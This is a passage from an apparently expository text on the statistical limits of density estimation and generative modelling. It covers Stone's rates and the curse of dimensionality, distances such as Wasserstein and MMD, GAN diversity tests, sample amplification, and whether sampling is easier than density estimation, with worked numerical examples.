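For example, let d = 2, s = 2 and m = 10, and treat the ripples as flat steps of height 0.01. A million observations put about 10,000 in each of the 100 cells. The raised half of a cell gets 5,050 of them on average and the lowered half 4,950, with a standard deviation of 50. The best guess about which half is raised is wrong about 16% of the time. A wrong guess gives an error of 0.02 everywhere in the cell, and hedging between the two possibilities does not reduce the average error. Every estimator therefore has an expected summed error of at least about 0.0032, averaged over the coin tosses. With 250,000 observations,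 the best guess is wrong about 31% of the time and the bound rises to about 0.006.

The proof of Stone's theorem for a single point compares the known density with a copy that has one bump, of height about n^(−s/(2s+d)), at that point. The two are so similar that the error probability of any test for telling them apart stays above a fixed level as n grows. To prove the result for the whole density, McDonald selects at least exp(m^d/8) patterns of ripples, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. An estimator with a small enough error could identify the right pattern, but the sample does not contain enough information to do so.

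Yang and Barron's *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* (1999) derives such rates by counting densities, without designing ripples for each new class. Let M(ε) be the logarithm of the largest number of densities in the class that are all more than ε apart. An estimator with an error well below ε could identify any one of them, which takes about M(ε) units of information. At the critical separation, n observations supply only on the order of nε² units, so the best achievable error is the ε at which nε² = M(ε). For smooth densities, M(ε) is of order ε^(−d/s), because that many cells can each hold a ripple of height ε, and the sign of each ripple can be chosen freely. Solving the equation gives ε = n^(−s/(2s+d)) again. The theorem covers integrated squared error and KL divergence for classes of densities that stay between two positive limits.

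### The curse of dimensionality

If we set all constants to one, the rate implies that reaching an error of ε takes roughly ε^(−(2s+d)/s) observations. For s = 2 and an error of 0.1, which is 10% of the uniform density on the unit cube, this is 10^((4+d)/2) observations.

| Dimension d | Share of the cube within one bump | Observations for an error of 0.1 | Observations for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
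| 1 | 0.32 | 316 | 1,789 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 32,000 | 716,000 |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^9 |
| 100 | 10^−50 | 10^52 | 4.5 × 10^67 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 10^−1,536 | 10^1,538 | 10^2,001 |

The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so a sample of 10^52 is already out of the question.

The second column shows why the required sample grows with the dimension. A bias of 0.1 allows bumps of width √0.1, or 0.316, and a standard deviation of 0.1 requires about 100 observations near each point. Neither requirement depends on the dimension, but a cube of side 0.316 contains 32% of the unit cube in one dimension, 10% in two and 0.001% in ten. Each added dimension divides this share by 3.16, so the sample must be 3.16 times as large to keep 100 observations in the cube, an exponential growth known as the curse of dimensionality.

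More smoothness offsets more dimensions, because the exponent depends only on the ratio d/s. With constants still at one, learning the density of images with 3,072 values would take only 10^7 examples if that density had about 614 derivatives of limited size. There is no known reason to believe that the density of photographs is this smooth.

The average distance from a new item to its nearest neighbour in the training set also grows with dimension. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online lecture notes, gives a lower bound on this average for points spread uniformly over the unit cube. With 1,000 points, the bound is 0.00025 in one dimension and 0.41 in ten. Increasing the number of points to a million lowers the ten-dimensional bound only to 0.21. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of a million points is still at least 2.1 away on average, while two random points are about 4.1 apart.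 The chapter's simulations show that the true distances in high dimensions are larger still, so an estimator that relies on nearby observations has almost none to use.

The best-known sample sizes of this kind are in Silverman's book. They are for estimating the height of a standard normal density at its peak with normal bumps of the best width, and the target is a relative mean squared error below 0.1. For any n, h and d, this error is exactly

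[1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2)]² + (1/n)[h^(−d)(2 + h²)^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)].

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Choosing the h that needs the fewest observations gives n = 4 in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five, about 842,000 in ten and about 19 trillion in twenty. Even with this many observations the estimate is rough, since a relative mean squared error of 0.1 means that the estimated height is typically off by 32%.

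### Constants and growing dimensions

Setting the constants to one is safe for comparing sample sizes when the dimension is fixed, but not for comparing them across dimensions. In the ripple construction, for example, a common choice is to multiply d one-dimensional profiles. If each profile's typical value is 0.7 times its peak, the product in 100 dimensions is typically about 3 × 10^−16 times its peak. Such a ripple is almost flat over most of its cell and contributes very little error, so the constant in the lower bound can shrink exponentially with the dimension.

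For the kernel estimate, the constants can also increase the sample size needed. In Silverman's case, which includes them exactly, the sample size grows about fourfold per added dimension between five and ten dimensions and more than fivefold between ten and twenty, compared with 3.16-fold in the rough calculation. Devroye (1988), in *Asymptotic performance bounds for the kernel estimate*, points out that lower bounds on the L1 error with explicit constants give the minimum sample size for a given accuracy, which a rate alone does not.

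McDonald worked out how the dimension enters the rate when d grows along with n. The result covers densities with the same degree of smoothness in every direction, measured on average over the whole space. The kernel estimate's bias becomes d·h^s because each of the d directions contributes to it. The best error is then of order (d^d/n^s)^(1/(2s+d)), and McDonald proves that no estimator improves on this rate. The remaining constants don't depend on d. If we set them to one, the factor d^d raises the sample size needed for an error of 0.1 with s = 2 from 10^7 to 10^12 in ten dimensions and from 10^52 to 10^152 in 100.

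McDonald's theorem implies that the error goes to zero only if d^d grows more slowly than n^s, so the dimension must grow slightly more slowly than the logarithm of n. For s = 2 and a trillion observations, d^d reaches n^s at about 19 dimensions. Squaring the sample size, to 10^24, raises this to only about 32.

One of McDonald's suggested applications shows how restrictive this is. A brain scan can record activity in about 30,000 small cubes, and researchers usually average these into 20 to 200 regions before studying how the regions depend on one another. They typically assume that the data are normally distributed, which a density estimate could test. But with 20 regions and s = 2, it takes about 10 trillion scans just for n^s to equal d^d.

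The lower bound applies only above a minimum sample size, a restriction McDonald attributes to the method of proof. With s = 2 and the limit on smoothness set to one, that minimum is more than 10^38 observations in ten dimensions. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows for very large samples, but it doesn't apply to a sample of a million or a billion. At those sizes, exact calculations for particular densities, like Silverman's, are better evidence.

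### Easier densities and practical tests

The lower bound is about the hardest densities in a class, and real populations may be easier to learn. Nothing suggests that photographs, for example, follow a uniform density covered in ripples. But the bound holds for the average over all patterns of ripples, so a typical pattern is about as hard to learn as the worst one.

The kernel estimate with ordinary nonnegative bumps converges at the slow rate even for simple densities. For any fixed one-dimensional density with enough derivatives, Carnegie Mellon's notes give the integrated squared error as approximately ¼σ⁴h⁴∫p″(x)²dx + ∫K(x)²dx/(nh). The first term is zero only if the density has no curvature, so even for a normal distribution the error falls no faster than n^(−4/5).

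Another estimator can do much better on a simple density if it starts from the right assumption. McDonald contrasts the slow rates with the usual squared error of d/n for a distribution from a known family with about d unknown parameters. In 100 dimensions, a squared error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 observations instead of 10^52. This improvement depends entirely on knowing the family, so a statistician who knows only that the density is smooth cannot count on it.

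*Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) questions the common view that kernel methods are of little use beyond a few dimensions. Scott and Wand found that using absolute instead of squared error to judge an estimate substantially reduces the required sample, and that a criterion based on relative variation reduces it further. They also gave an example of a kernel estimate in ten dimensions. These savings come from constant factors, since the exponent in Stone's theorem for regression is the same for absolute and squared errors.

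Scott and Wand suggested that the curse of dimensionality is as much "the lack of full rank as sparseness ...". Data lack full rank when some recorded values are nearly determined by the others, so the items vary in fewer directions than the number of values suggests. A kernel estimate with equally wide bumps in all directions then spreads probability into regions where no items exist. A method that could find the directions in which the data vary would face a lower-dimensional problem.

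Ledl tested kernel density estimates by using them to sort items into two classes. He generated 20 data sets with ten dimensions from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and added one set of insurance data. He used 600 items from each class to estimate its density and another 100 to test the result. Before estimating the densities, he reduced the ten dimensions to between two and five, keeping the directions with the most variation. He compared the kernel estimates with two classical methods that treat each class as a normal distribution, and called the kernel results "quite disappointing".

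This result is some evidence that the curse already matters in a few dimensions, even when the simpler model is wrong. In five dimensions, 600 observations are fewer than the 768 in Silverman's case, which give the height of a peak only to within about a third. However, classification differs from density estimation because it only requires knowing which of two densities is higher at a given point. Ledl adds that the usual rules for choosing the width give little weight to the tails, where more of the data lie as the dimension grows.

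Carnegie Mellon's notes call it hopeless to estimate a high-dimensional density precisely, as measured by squared error or similar metrics. They propose settling for an estimate that finds the regions with most of the probability. One way is to fix the bumps' width h and estimate the blurred density, the true density averaged over the bumps. The kernel estimate is unbiased for this blurred density, and its error falls roughly as n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

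The dimension still affects the constant. The chance of an error above ε falls as exp(−c·nh^d·ε²) for some constant c, so the sample size must be of order 1/(h^d·ε²). For h = 0.316 and ε = 0.1, this is 100 × 3.16^d, the sample size in the table above. Blurring helps only if the bumps are wide enough to contain a reasonable share of the data, and in 100 dimensions a cube must be 0.87 wide to contain even a millionth of the unit cube's volume.

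## How the choice of distance changes the limit

Estimating a blurred density is easier because blurring removes fine detail, and changing the distance used to measure the error can have a similar effect. Suppose the population has 20 dimensions and a density with two derivatives of limited size. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 10^12 times as many examples in total variation distance, about 10^8 times as many in Wasserstein distance, and only 100 times as many in maximum mean discrepancy.

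### Measuring distance with tests

A test is a function that assigns a number to every item. We can compare its average under the population distribution with its average under the model distribution. In the parcel example, let the test be the number of days. Its average is 1.75 under the population, 2 under model A and 2.25 under model B, so the gaps are 0.25 and 0.5 days.

A set F of tests defines a distance between distributions P and Q, which is the largest gap that any test in the set produces:

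d(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|,

where E_P f is the average of f over items from P. Two distributions are close if no test in the set has very different averages under them. Adding tests to the set can increase the distance but never reduce it.

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest gap is the total variation distance, because it is attained by the function that equals 1 on the outcomes more probable under P and 0 elsewhere. If F contains every function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance. The number of days is such a function, and its gaps of 0.25 for model A and 0.5 for model B equal their Wasserstein distances. Moving probability by an average distance w changes the average of such a function by at most w, so no function in F has a gap larger than the Wasserstein distance.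 By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the largest gap equals that distance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses much smoother tests. They are built from a measure of similarity between items, such as k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2), which is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for distant ones. Each test is a weighted sum of similarities to fixed items, with a limit on the test's overall size. MMD is the largest gap between a test's average under P and its average under Q. Its square equals the average similarity of two independent items from P, plus the same average for Q, minus twice the average similarity between an item from P and one from Q.

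### Why smoother tests need less data

Here t is the smoothness of the density (called s in the previous section) and s is the smoothness of the tests. The best estimator's worst-case error falls as n^(−(s+t)/(2t+d)), but never faster than n^(−1/2). Liang (2018) proves this in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, as do Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018) in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*. Setting s = 0 gives Stone's rate, and s = 1 gives the rate for the Wasserstein distance. Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, obtain the same rates for total variation and Wasserstein distance over a broader family of densities.

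The ripple construction explains the exponent. With m^d cells, each ripple in the density has a width of 1/m and a height of at most about m^(−t). To detect these ripples, a test has to be high where the density is raised and low where it is lowered, so it needs ripples of the same width. The smoothness assumption on the test limits the height of its ripples to about m^(−s). The gap between the two averages is therefore about m^(−(s+t)). When m is about n^(1/(2t+d)), the sample is too small to show which half of each cell is raised, and substituting this m gives a rate of n^(−(s+t)/(2t+d)).

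The limit of n^(−1/2) comes from the two coins. With n observations, we can determine the average of even a single test only to within about 1/√n.

Whether this limit applies depends on how s compares with d/2. Estimating the probabilities of m^d cells by counting gives a summed error of about √(m^d/n), as for a die with m^d faces. A test that varies from cell to cell has a height of at most about m^(−s), so these errors contribute about m^(d/2−s)/√n to the distance. If s is greater than d/2, this contribution shrinks as the cells get finer, and the total error stays of order 1/√n without smoothing. If s is less than d/2, it grows, and a good estimator has to smooth away the finest detail.

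Singh and colleagues found that the best amount of smoothing does not depend on s, so the width that is best for squared error is also best, up to a constant factor, for the Wasserstein distance. A statistician can therefore choose the width by leave-one-out cross-validation without deciding in advance which of these distances matters.

For d = 20 and t = 2, the rates are as follows.

| Distance | Estimator | Error falls as | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error |
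|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation or L2 (root of the integrated squared error) | Smoothed | n^(−1/12) | 10^12 times |
| Total variation | Raw empirical distribution | Does not fall | No amount is enough |
| Wasserstein | Smoothed | n^(−1/8) | 10^8 times |
| Wasserstein | Raw empirical distribution | n^(−1/20) | 10^20 times |
| Tests with four limited derivatives | Smoothed | n^(−1/4) | 10^4 times |
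| Maximum mean discrepancy | Raw empirical distribution | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |

These factors do not depend on the unknown constants in the rates, but they apply only once the sample is large enough for the rates to hold. The curse of dimensionality also remains for any fixed s. To reach the n^(−1/2) rate, the tests need ten bounded derivatives in 20 dimensions and 1,536 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

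The rate is faster in Wasserstein distance because that distance is less sensitive to fine ripples in the density, not because the density can be estimated more accurately. For example, ripples with a width of 0.1 and a height of 0.01 satisfy a smoothness assumption with t = 2, and adding them to a density moves the distribution a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.001. An estimate with a Wasserstein error of 0.001 may therefore have errors of 0.01 in the density. When t = 2, a Wasserstein error of δ allows a density error of about δ^(2/3). The Wasserstein rate of n^(−1/8) then becomes n^(−1/12), which is the rate for estimating the density directly.

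### When replaying the training set is optimal

The Wasserstein distance between a continuous population and the empirical distribution is at least the average distance from a new item to its nearest training example, because all the probability has to move onto the training examples. For a million points spread uniformly over the ten-dimensional unit cube, this average is at least 0.21, by the bound in the previous section. It shrinks as n^(−1/d) however smooth the density is. A smoothed estimate can do better because it also puts probability in the gaps between training examples.

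Without smoothness assumptions, no estimator improves on the n^(−1/d) rate. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the empirical distribution is typically as good as any other estimator, up to a constant factor. For example, if the population lies on a grid of n points, the points are about n^(−1/d) apart, and n observations are too few to learn all n probabilities with a small total error. Some fixed share of the probability is therefore in the wrong place and has to move at least one grid step.

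Some populations are much easier to learn. If all the probability lies on k points, Singh and Póczos give an error of order √(k/n), whatever the dimension of the space around them. On a line, the empirical distribution also has an error of order n^(−1/2), so smoothing cannot improve the rate. But if the density fills a region of three or more dimensions, Singh and colleagues show that even slight smoothness in the density lets a smoothed estimate converge faster than the empirical distribution.

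Another version of the Wasserstein distance averages the squared distance moved and takes the square root. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, found that how fast the error shrinks in this distance depends on whether the density stays above some positive level. If the population consists of two clumps one unit apart, with nothing between them, n observations tell us each clump's share only to within about 1/√n, so about that much probability may have to cross the gap. The error is then about n^(−1/2) in the ordinary Wasserstein distance, but the square root of that, n^(−1/4), in the squared version.

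### Zero probabilities and KL divergence

A model that gives probability zero to a possible outcome, as model C does in the parcel example, has infinite KL divergence, even if the outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance. Giving that outcome a probability of 10^(−20) instead adds only about 2.5 × 10^(−8) to the divergence, even though that probability is far too low. Language models avoid infinite divergences because they give a positive probability to every possible next piece of text.

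The empirical distribution of continuous data has an infinite KL divergence from the population at every sample size. A tiny shift can also make the divergence infinite. Suppose the population is uniform along a line segment in the plane and the model produces the same segment shifted sideways by 0.001. The KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (Tang and Yang, 2022) uses distances based on tests for this reason, since a model of data on an unknown thin surface will rarely put its probability on exactly the right surface.

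### What a coarse test misses

If the similarity measure never exceeds 1, the expected squared MMD between a population and the empirical distribution of n samples from it is at most 1/n, for every population in any dimension. A program that replays 10,000 stored photographs is therefore typically within an MMD of 0.01 of the population, although it never produces a new photograph. Singh and colleagues accordingly call MMD "a very weak metric".

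A model can also pass such a test while getting the shape of the density badly wrong. For example, the density φ(x)(1 + cos 10x), where φ is the standard normal density, swings between zero and 2φ(x) about every 0.63 units. Its total variation distance from the normal distribution is 0.32 and its Wasserstein distance is 0.064, but its MMD with the similarity measure exp(−(x − y)²/2) is about 3 × 10^(−8). The MMD between a normal sample and the normal distribution is larger than this until the sample has about 440 trillion observations.

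A better test compares the average of cos 10x, which is 0 under the normal distribution and 0.5 under the rippled one, so 100 observations are enough to tell them apart. But a statistician has to know which test to use. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators, compares only the averages and covariances of image features, so it can also miss other differences.

Using a set of tests that contains every plausible ripple does not solve the problem, because the distance is then hard to measure. Liang reports that when s is less than d/2, estimating the distance between two unknown distributions from samples of each is as hard as estimating a distribution to the same accuracy, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 20 and t = 2, measuring a model's Wasserstein distance from the population ten times more accurately takes up to about 10^8 times as many examples.

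### Generative adversarial networks

These questions became practical with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that scores each image. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images above generated ones, and the generator to raise the scores of its own images. The discriminator therefore supplies the tests, and the generator's training reduces the largest gap that a network of the discriminator's size can find.

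Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the generator learns the population distribution if the networks, the sample and the computing time are all large enough. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens at realistic sizes. It first considers a discriminator that can compute every test in the Wasserstein set. The population is a normal distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre. Unless the number of examples grows exponentially with d, the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and the population is at least 1.1. A generator that memorizes the training set would match it perfectly and still be at least that far from the population.

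A discriminator with p adjustable parameters can compute only some tests, which makes its results on samples more reliable. Arora and colleagues prove that about p/ε² examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough for the gap on the samples to be within ε of the gap on the full distributions. The proof resembles Canonne's for a die, but replaces the list of events with a finite list of discriminators, obtained by rounding the parameters. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length, which is roughly proportional to p, so it does not depend directly on the number of pixels. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a similar guarantee for any small enough set of discriminators, regardless of the generator's size.

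Because the same theorem applies to the empirical distribution, a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish the population from a fixed collection of about p/ε² images. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million images before the logarithmic factor and constants. A generator that produces only those images passes the test almost perfectly, even if the population is far more varied. More training data does not help, because the limit depends on the size of the discriminator. The images need not come from the training set, so checking for copies of training images would not reveal the problem.

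Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real GANs have this problem. Their method uses the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, the chance of a duplicate among M outputs is about 1 − exp(−M²/(2N)), which reaches one half when M is about 1.2√N. They generated batches of images, used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked them by eye for near-duplicates. When about half the batches of size M contained a duplicate, they estimated that the generator could produce at most about M² distinct images.

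Researchers trained several GANs on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. With a standard design, DCGAN, a batch of 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the generator could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. With another design, ALI, it took a batch of 1,000 to find duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces looked different from the nearest training photographs, so the generators were not simply copying.

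The same test gave very different results across the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Arora and Zhang used Stacked GAN, a model that generates pictures of a requested category. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. They estimated that the model could produce about 2,500 distinct car pictures, while CIFAR-10 contains 6,000.

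In another experiment, Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator of a DCGAN and left the other settings unchanged. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. This agrees with the theory, but they describe it as a crude first test.

The estimates depend on the assumption that all images are equally likely. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time, but otherwise has unlimited variety, would usually repeat itself within 20 outputs. It fails to match the population even though its repertoire is not small. The result also depends on what the inspector counts as a duplicate. If every celebrity had the same number of photographs, a batch of 400 real CelebA pictures would contain about seven pairs showing the same person, usually in different poses. The method also fails for blurry images, because people cannot tell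 whether two of them are the same.

*Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2018) presents the birthday test and a theorem about designs such as ALI, which also train a network to turn images back into codes. Some researchers had hoped the extra network would prevent a loss of variety. The theorem shows that the training objective of these designs can still be nearly optimal when the generator produces few distinct images.

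*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) shows that, with a suitable choice of discriminators, a GAN can learn a distribution in Wasserstein distance from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with dimension. The discriminators only need to be good at distinguishing the distributions that the particular generator can produce. The result requires the population to be close to one of these distributions, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness.

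Smoothing the training data also helps. Liang compares a GAN trained to match the raw empirical distribution with one trained to match a smoothed version. The guaranteed error is of order n^(−s/d) for the raw target, up to a logarithmic factor and with a rate no faster than n^(−1/2), and n^(−(s+t)/(2t+d)) for the smoothed one. Both errors also include the distance from the population to the closest distribution the generator can produce. Instance noise, a common training technique, has this smoothing effect because adding random noise to each real image during training replaces the empirical distribution with a kernel estimate.

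## Generating samples compared with estimating the density

An image generator can produce pictures without computing their density, so one could object that limits on density estimation do not apply to it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares how well the main families of models handle the two tasks. GANs produce samples but give no densities. Diffusion models also produce samples, but computing a density with one is usually intractable. Variational autoencoders, which decode random numbers into items and train a second network to do the reverse, give only a lower bound on an item's probability. Normalizing flows, which turn random numbers into items through reversible steps, can both sample and compute probabilities, as can language models.

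Learning to sample from a distribution takes about as many training examples as learning its density, because anyone who has a good sampler can run it many times and estimate the density from its outputs. Learning to sample can still take less computing time. Adding a few items to an existing sample is a different and much easier task.

### The error of a sampler

A sampler turns a training set S and some random numbers into an item. If S stays fixed and the random numbers change from run to run, the outputs follow a model distribution, Q_S. Singh and colleagues define the sampler's error on a population distribution P as

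E_S[ℓ(P, Q_S)],

where ℓ is the chosen distance and E_S is the average over training sets of n examples.

This definition averages the distance over training sets, so a program that replays its training examples has a total variation error of 1 on any continuous population. If the definition instead averaged the output distributions before taking the distance, the same program would have an error of zero, as it does when every run gets a fresh training set.

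A sampler that replays its training examples has a large error only under distances that can detect replaying, and maximum mean discrepancy is not one of them. The error is measured between the sampler's outputs and the true distribution P, not the training set, so it also rises when the sampler leaves out part of the population. Nobody can calculate this error for photographs, because their P is unknown.

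### From samples to a density estimate

After training a sampler on n examples, a programmer can draw any number m of outputs from it without collecting more data, and build a kernel estimate from them. As m grows, this estimate approaches Q_S, so its distance from P approaches the distance between Q_S and P. The procedure uses only n examples from the population, so it is a density estimator, and the lower bounds on density estimation apply to it.

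Singh and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. For a given class of distributions, let D(n) be the minimax risk of density estimation from n examples and G(n) the minimax risk of sampling. Then D(n) ≤ C·G(n) under four assumptions:

- The distance satisfies ℓ(P₁, P₃) ≤ C[ℓ(P₁, P₂) + ℓ(P₂, P₃)]. For total variation and Wasserstein distance, this is the triangle inequality and C is 1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure behind the original GAN, C is 2.
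- D(m) goes to zero as m grows.
- The programmer can draw as many random inputs for the sampler as needed.
- Some samplers with nearly the smallest possible worst-case error have output distributions that belong to the class themselves.

To prove this, let P̂ be the density estimate from the m outputs. By the inequality for ℓ, ℓ(P, P̂) is at most C[ℓ(P, Q_S) + ℓ(Q_S, P̂)]. The average of ℓ(P, Q_S) over training sets is the sampler's error, which is at most about G(n). Since Q_S belongs to the class, the average of ℓ(Q_S, P̂) for a good estimator is at most about D(m), which shrinks to zero as the programmer takes more outputs.

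The condition on D(m) excludes Devroye's fat classes, for which no amount of data guarantees a small error. Singh and colleagues call the condition on the samplers' output distributions "the most mysterious", because theorists know little about the best samplers for large classes. They argue that this condition may not be very restrictive, since a nearly optimal sampler's output distribution must be close to a member of the class.

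Generating samples takes as much data as estimating the density if computing time is unlimited and the estimator may return any distribution. A sampler that uses r random bits has 2^r possible inputs, and the probability of an item is the share of these inputs that produce it. Tewari gives this formula as a way to turn any generator into a program that computes probabilities. Each training set therefore determines a complete table of output probabilities, even if nobody has time to write it out. The rule that assigns a table to each training set is an estimator, so any lower bound on the data needed by all estimators also holds for all samplers. Conversely, one can draw samples from any density estimate, so sampling needs no more data than density estimation.

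For example, with all constants set to one, learning a ten-dimensional density with two derivatives of limited size to within 0.1 takes about 10 million examples. Suppose a training method could produce a sampler with an error of 0.1 from 100,000 examples for every density in this class. A statistician could then run the sampler enough times to estimate the density to within about 0.1 from those 100,000 examples, which is impossible. If an image generator does well with fewer examples than the worst case requires, the distribution of photographs must be easier to learn than the worst one in the class, and its density is then easier to estimate too. The theorem is about worst cases, but the inequality in its proof holds for every distribution in the class, so the same argument works for average errors.

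### Adding a few items to a sample

Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) study a less demanding task in *Sample Amplification*. A procedure receives n draws from the population and must return a larger set of m items that passes for m independent draws. The judge knows the population distribution exactly and has unlimited computing time, but never sees the original n draws. The procedure succeeds if, for every distribution in the class, the distribution of the returned set is within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the distribution of m independent draws. This distance treats the original n draws as random, whereas a sampler's error is defined with them held fixed.

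One toss can be added to a record of coin tosses almost undetectably. The procedure tosses a new coin whose probability of heads equals the observed frequency of heads and inserts the result at a random place in the record. If the original record has 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads in the extended record has the same average as in 10,001 genuine tosses, and its variance is 2,500.75 instead of 2,500.25. The total variation distance between the extended record and 10,001 genuine tosses is only about 0.00005, although the observed frequency differs from the true probability by 0.004 on average.

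For distributions on k outcomes, Axelrod and colleagues prove that a procedure can add on the order of n/√k items to a sample of n draws, and that no procedure can beat this by more than a constant factor. Amplification therefore becomes possible at about √k draws, while learning the distribution to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of k. Apart from changes that make the proof easier, the procedure draws the extra items from the empirical distribution and shuffles them in with the originals.

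The √k comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose the population consists of a million equally likely items, drawn from a far larger set of possible ones. An invented item would almost certainly lie outside the population, and the judge would reject it, so the procedure can only repeat items it already has. A hundred genuine draws almost never contain a repeat, so the judge would notice an added one. But 5,000 draws contain about 12.5 pairs of identical items on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. One more pair is hard to notice, and the extended set is only about 0.11 away from 5,001 genuine draws in total variation distance. A sampler trained on the same 5,000 draws would still do very badly, because they include at most 0.5% of the population.

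The judge can limit the gain by counting distinct items. A larger genuine sample contains more of them, and the procedure cannot supply new ones. Once it adds well over n/√k extra items, the shortfall in distinct items exceeds the normal variation in the count.

### Ten extra draws in 10,000 dimensions

Axelrod and colleagues show that, for a normal distribution in d dimensions with a known covariance and an unknown mean, a sample of n draws can be enlarged by at most about n/√d draws. Learning the distribution takes on the order of d draws.

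Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate has variance 1 and n is 1,000. The average of the draws then misses the true mean by about √(d/n), or 3.2. A normal distribution centred on this average has a total variation distance of about 0.89 from the population, so 1,000 draws are far too few to learn it. But n/√d is 10, and it is possible to generate ten extra draws.

The average of the draws contains all their information about the true mean. The draws' deviations from their average follow a known distribution, so a procedure can generate deviations for a set of any size. To imitate 1,010 draws, the procedure lacks only a sufficiently accurate average. Its average comes from 1,000 draws, so the variance of that average in each coordinate is 1/1,000 instead of 1/1,010, about 1% too large.

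A judge who knows the true mean can average the points and add up the squared errors of that average over all 10,000 coordinates. This sum has a mean of 9.90 for 1,010 genuine draws and 10 for the imitation, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both cases. The difference is too small to detect reliably, and the total variation distance is about 0.28, within the limit of 1/3. With 100 extra points instead of 10, the mean sums would differ by more than six standard deviations.

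The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes in 10,000 dimensions. In every row, the extended set is about 0.28 away from genuine draws.

| Original draws | Total variation distance of the learned distribution from the population | Extra draws (n/√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 0.999 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 10,000 |

Axelrod and colleagues' procedure draws new points around the sample average, then shifts the original points slightly. Without the shift, it fails when n is well below d/ln d. Suppose the procedure without the shift adds one point to 200 draws in 10,000 dimensions. The judge can measure how far each point lies from the average of the others in the direction of the true mean. A genuine draw lies about 7 units in that direction, with a standard deviation of 1, but the added point lies near zero.

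The square-root pattern does not hold for every class of distributions. *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives one example in which amplification needs far fewer than √d samples and another in which it needs far more.

### Why amplification does not contradict the theorem

Amplification can succeed with less data than learning needs because the judge never sees the original draws. Axelrod and colleagues note that if the judge did see them, amplification would be equivalent to learning. In the example with a million items, the judge would recognize the extra item as a copy. In the 10,000-dimensional example, ten points drawn around the sample average would each be shifted from the true mean by about 3.2 standard deviations, in a direction the judge could calculate from the original draws. Their average would be shifted by about ten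 of its own standard deviations.

An amplifier can add only a small number of convincing draws. If it could turn 1,000 draws into 100,000 convincing ones, a statistician could use them to estimate the mean far more accurately than 1,000 draws allow. The limit applies to every procedure that starts from 1,000 draws, including one that applies an amplifier repeatedly to its own output. A sampler can produce any number of draws, but if it draws from a normal distribution centred on the wrong mean, averaging enough of them reveals the error.

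Both situations occur with generative models. People who evaluate an image generator usually don't accept copies of training images as new pictures, so they are asking whether it has learned the distribution. Researchers also train classifiers on a mix of original and generated images. The training algorithm doesn't need to tell the two apart, so this use is closer to amplification.

The added items contain no new information, but they can help an algorithm that uses its data inefficiently. In a toy example, Axelrod and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in an outcome a linear model cannot explain, and adding two artificial data points made a standard estimator of this quantity more accurate.

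### Sampling and computing probabilities in reasonable time

Sampling and density estimation are equivalent if computing time is ignored. When the input is r random bits, counting the inputs that lead to a given output takes 2^r steps, which is about 10^90 for r = 300. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, therefore distinguish between a generator, which produces items, and an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given item.

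In one example, a circuit flips hidden fair coins and outputs a string of bits. Each bit depends on at most k of the coins and is 1 if any of them lands heads. Different bits may share coins. For any fixed k, an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the circuit exactly from its outputs. A group of bits that depends on u different coins is all zeros with probability 1/2^u, so the algorithm can work out which bits share coins from how often different groups are all zeros.

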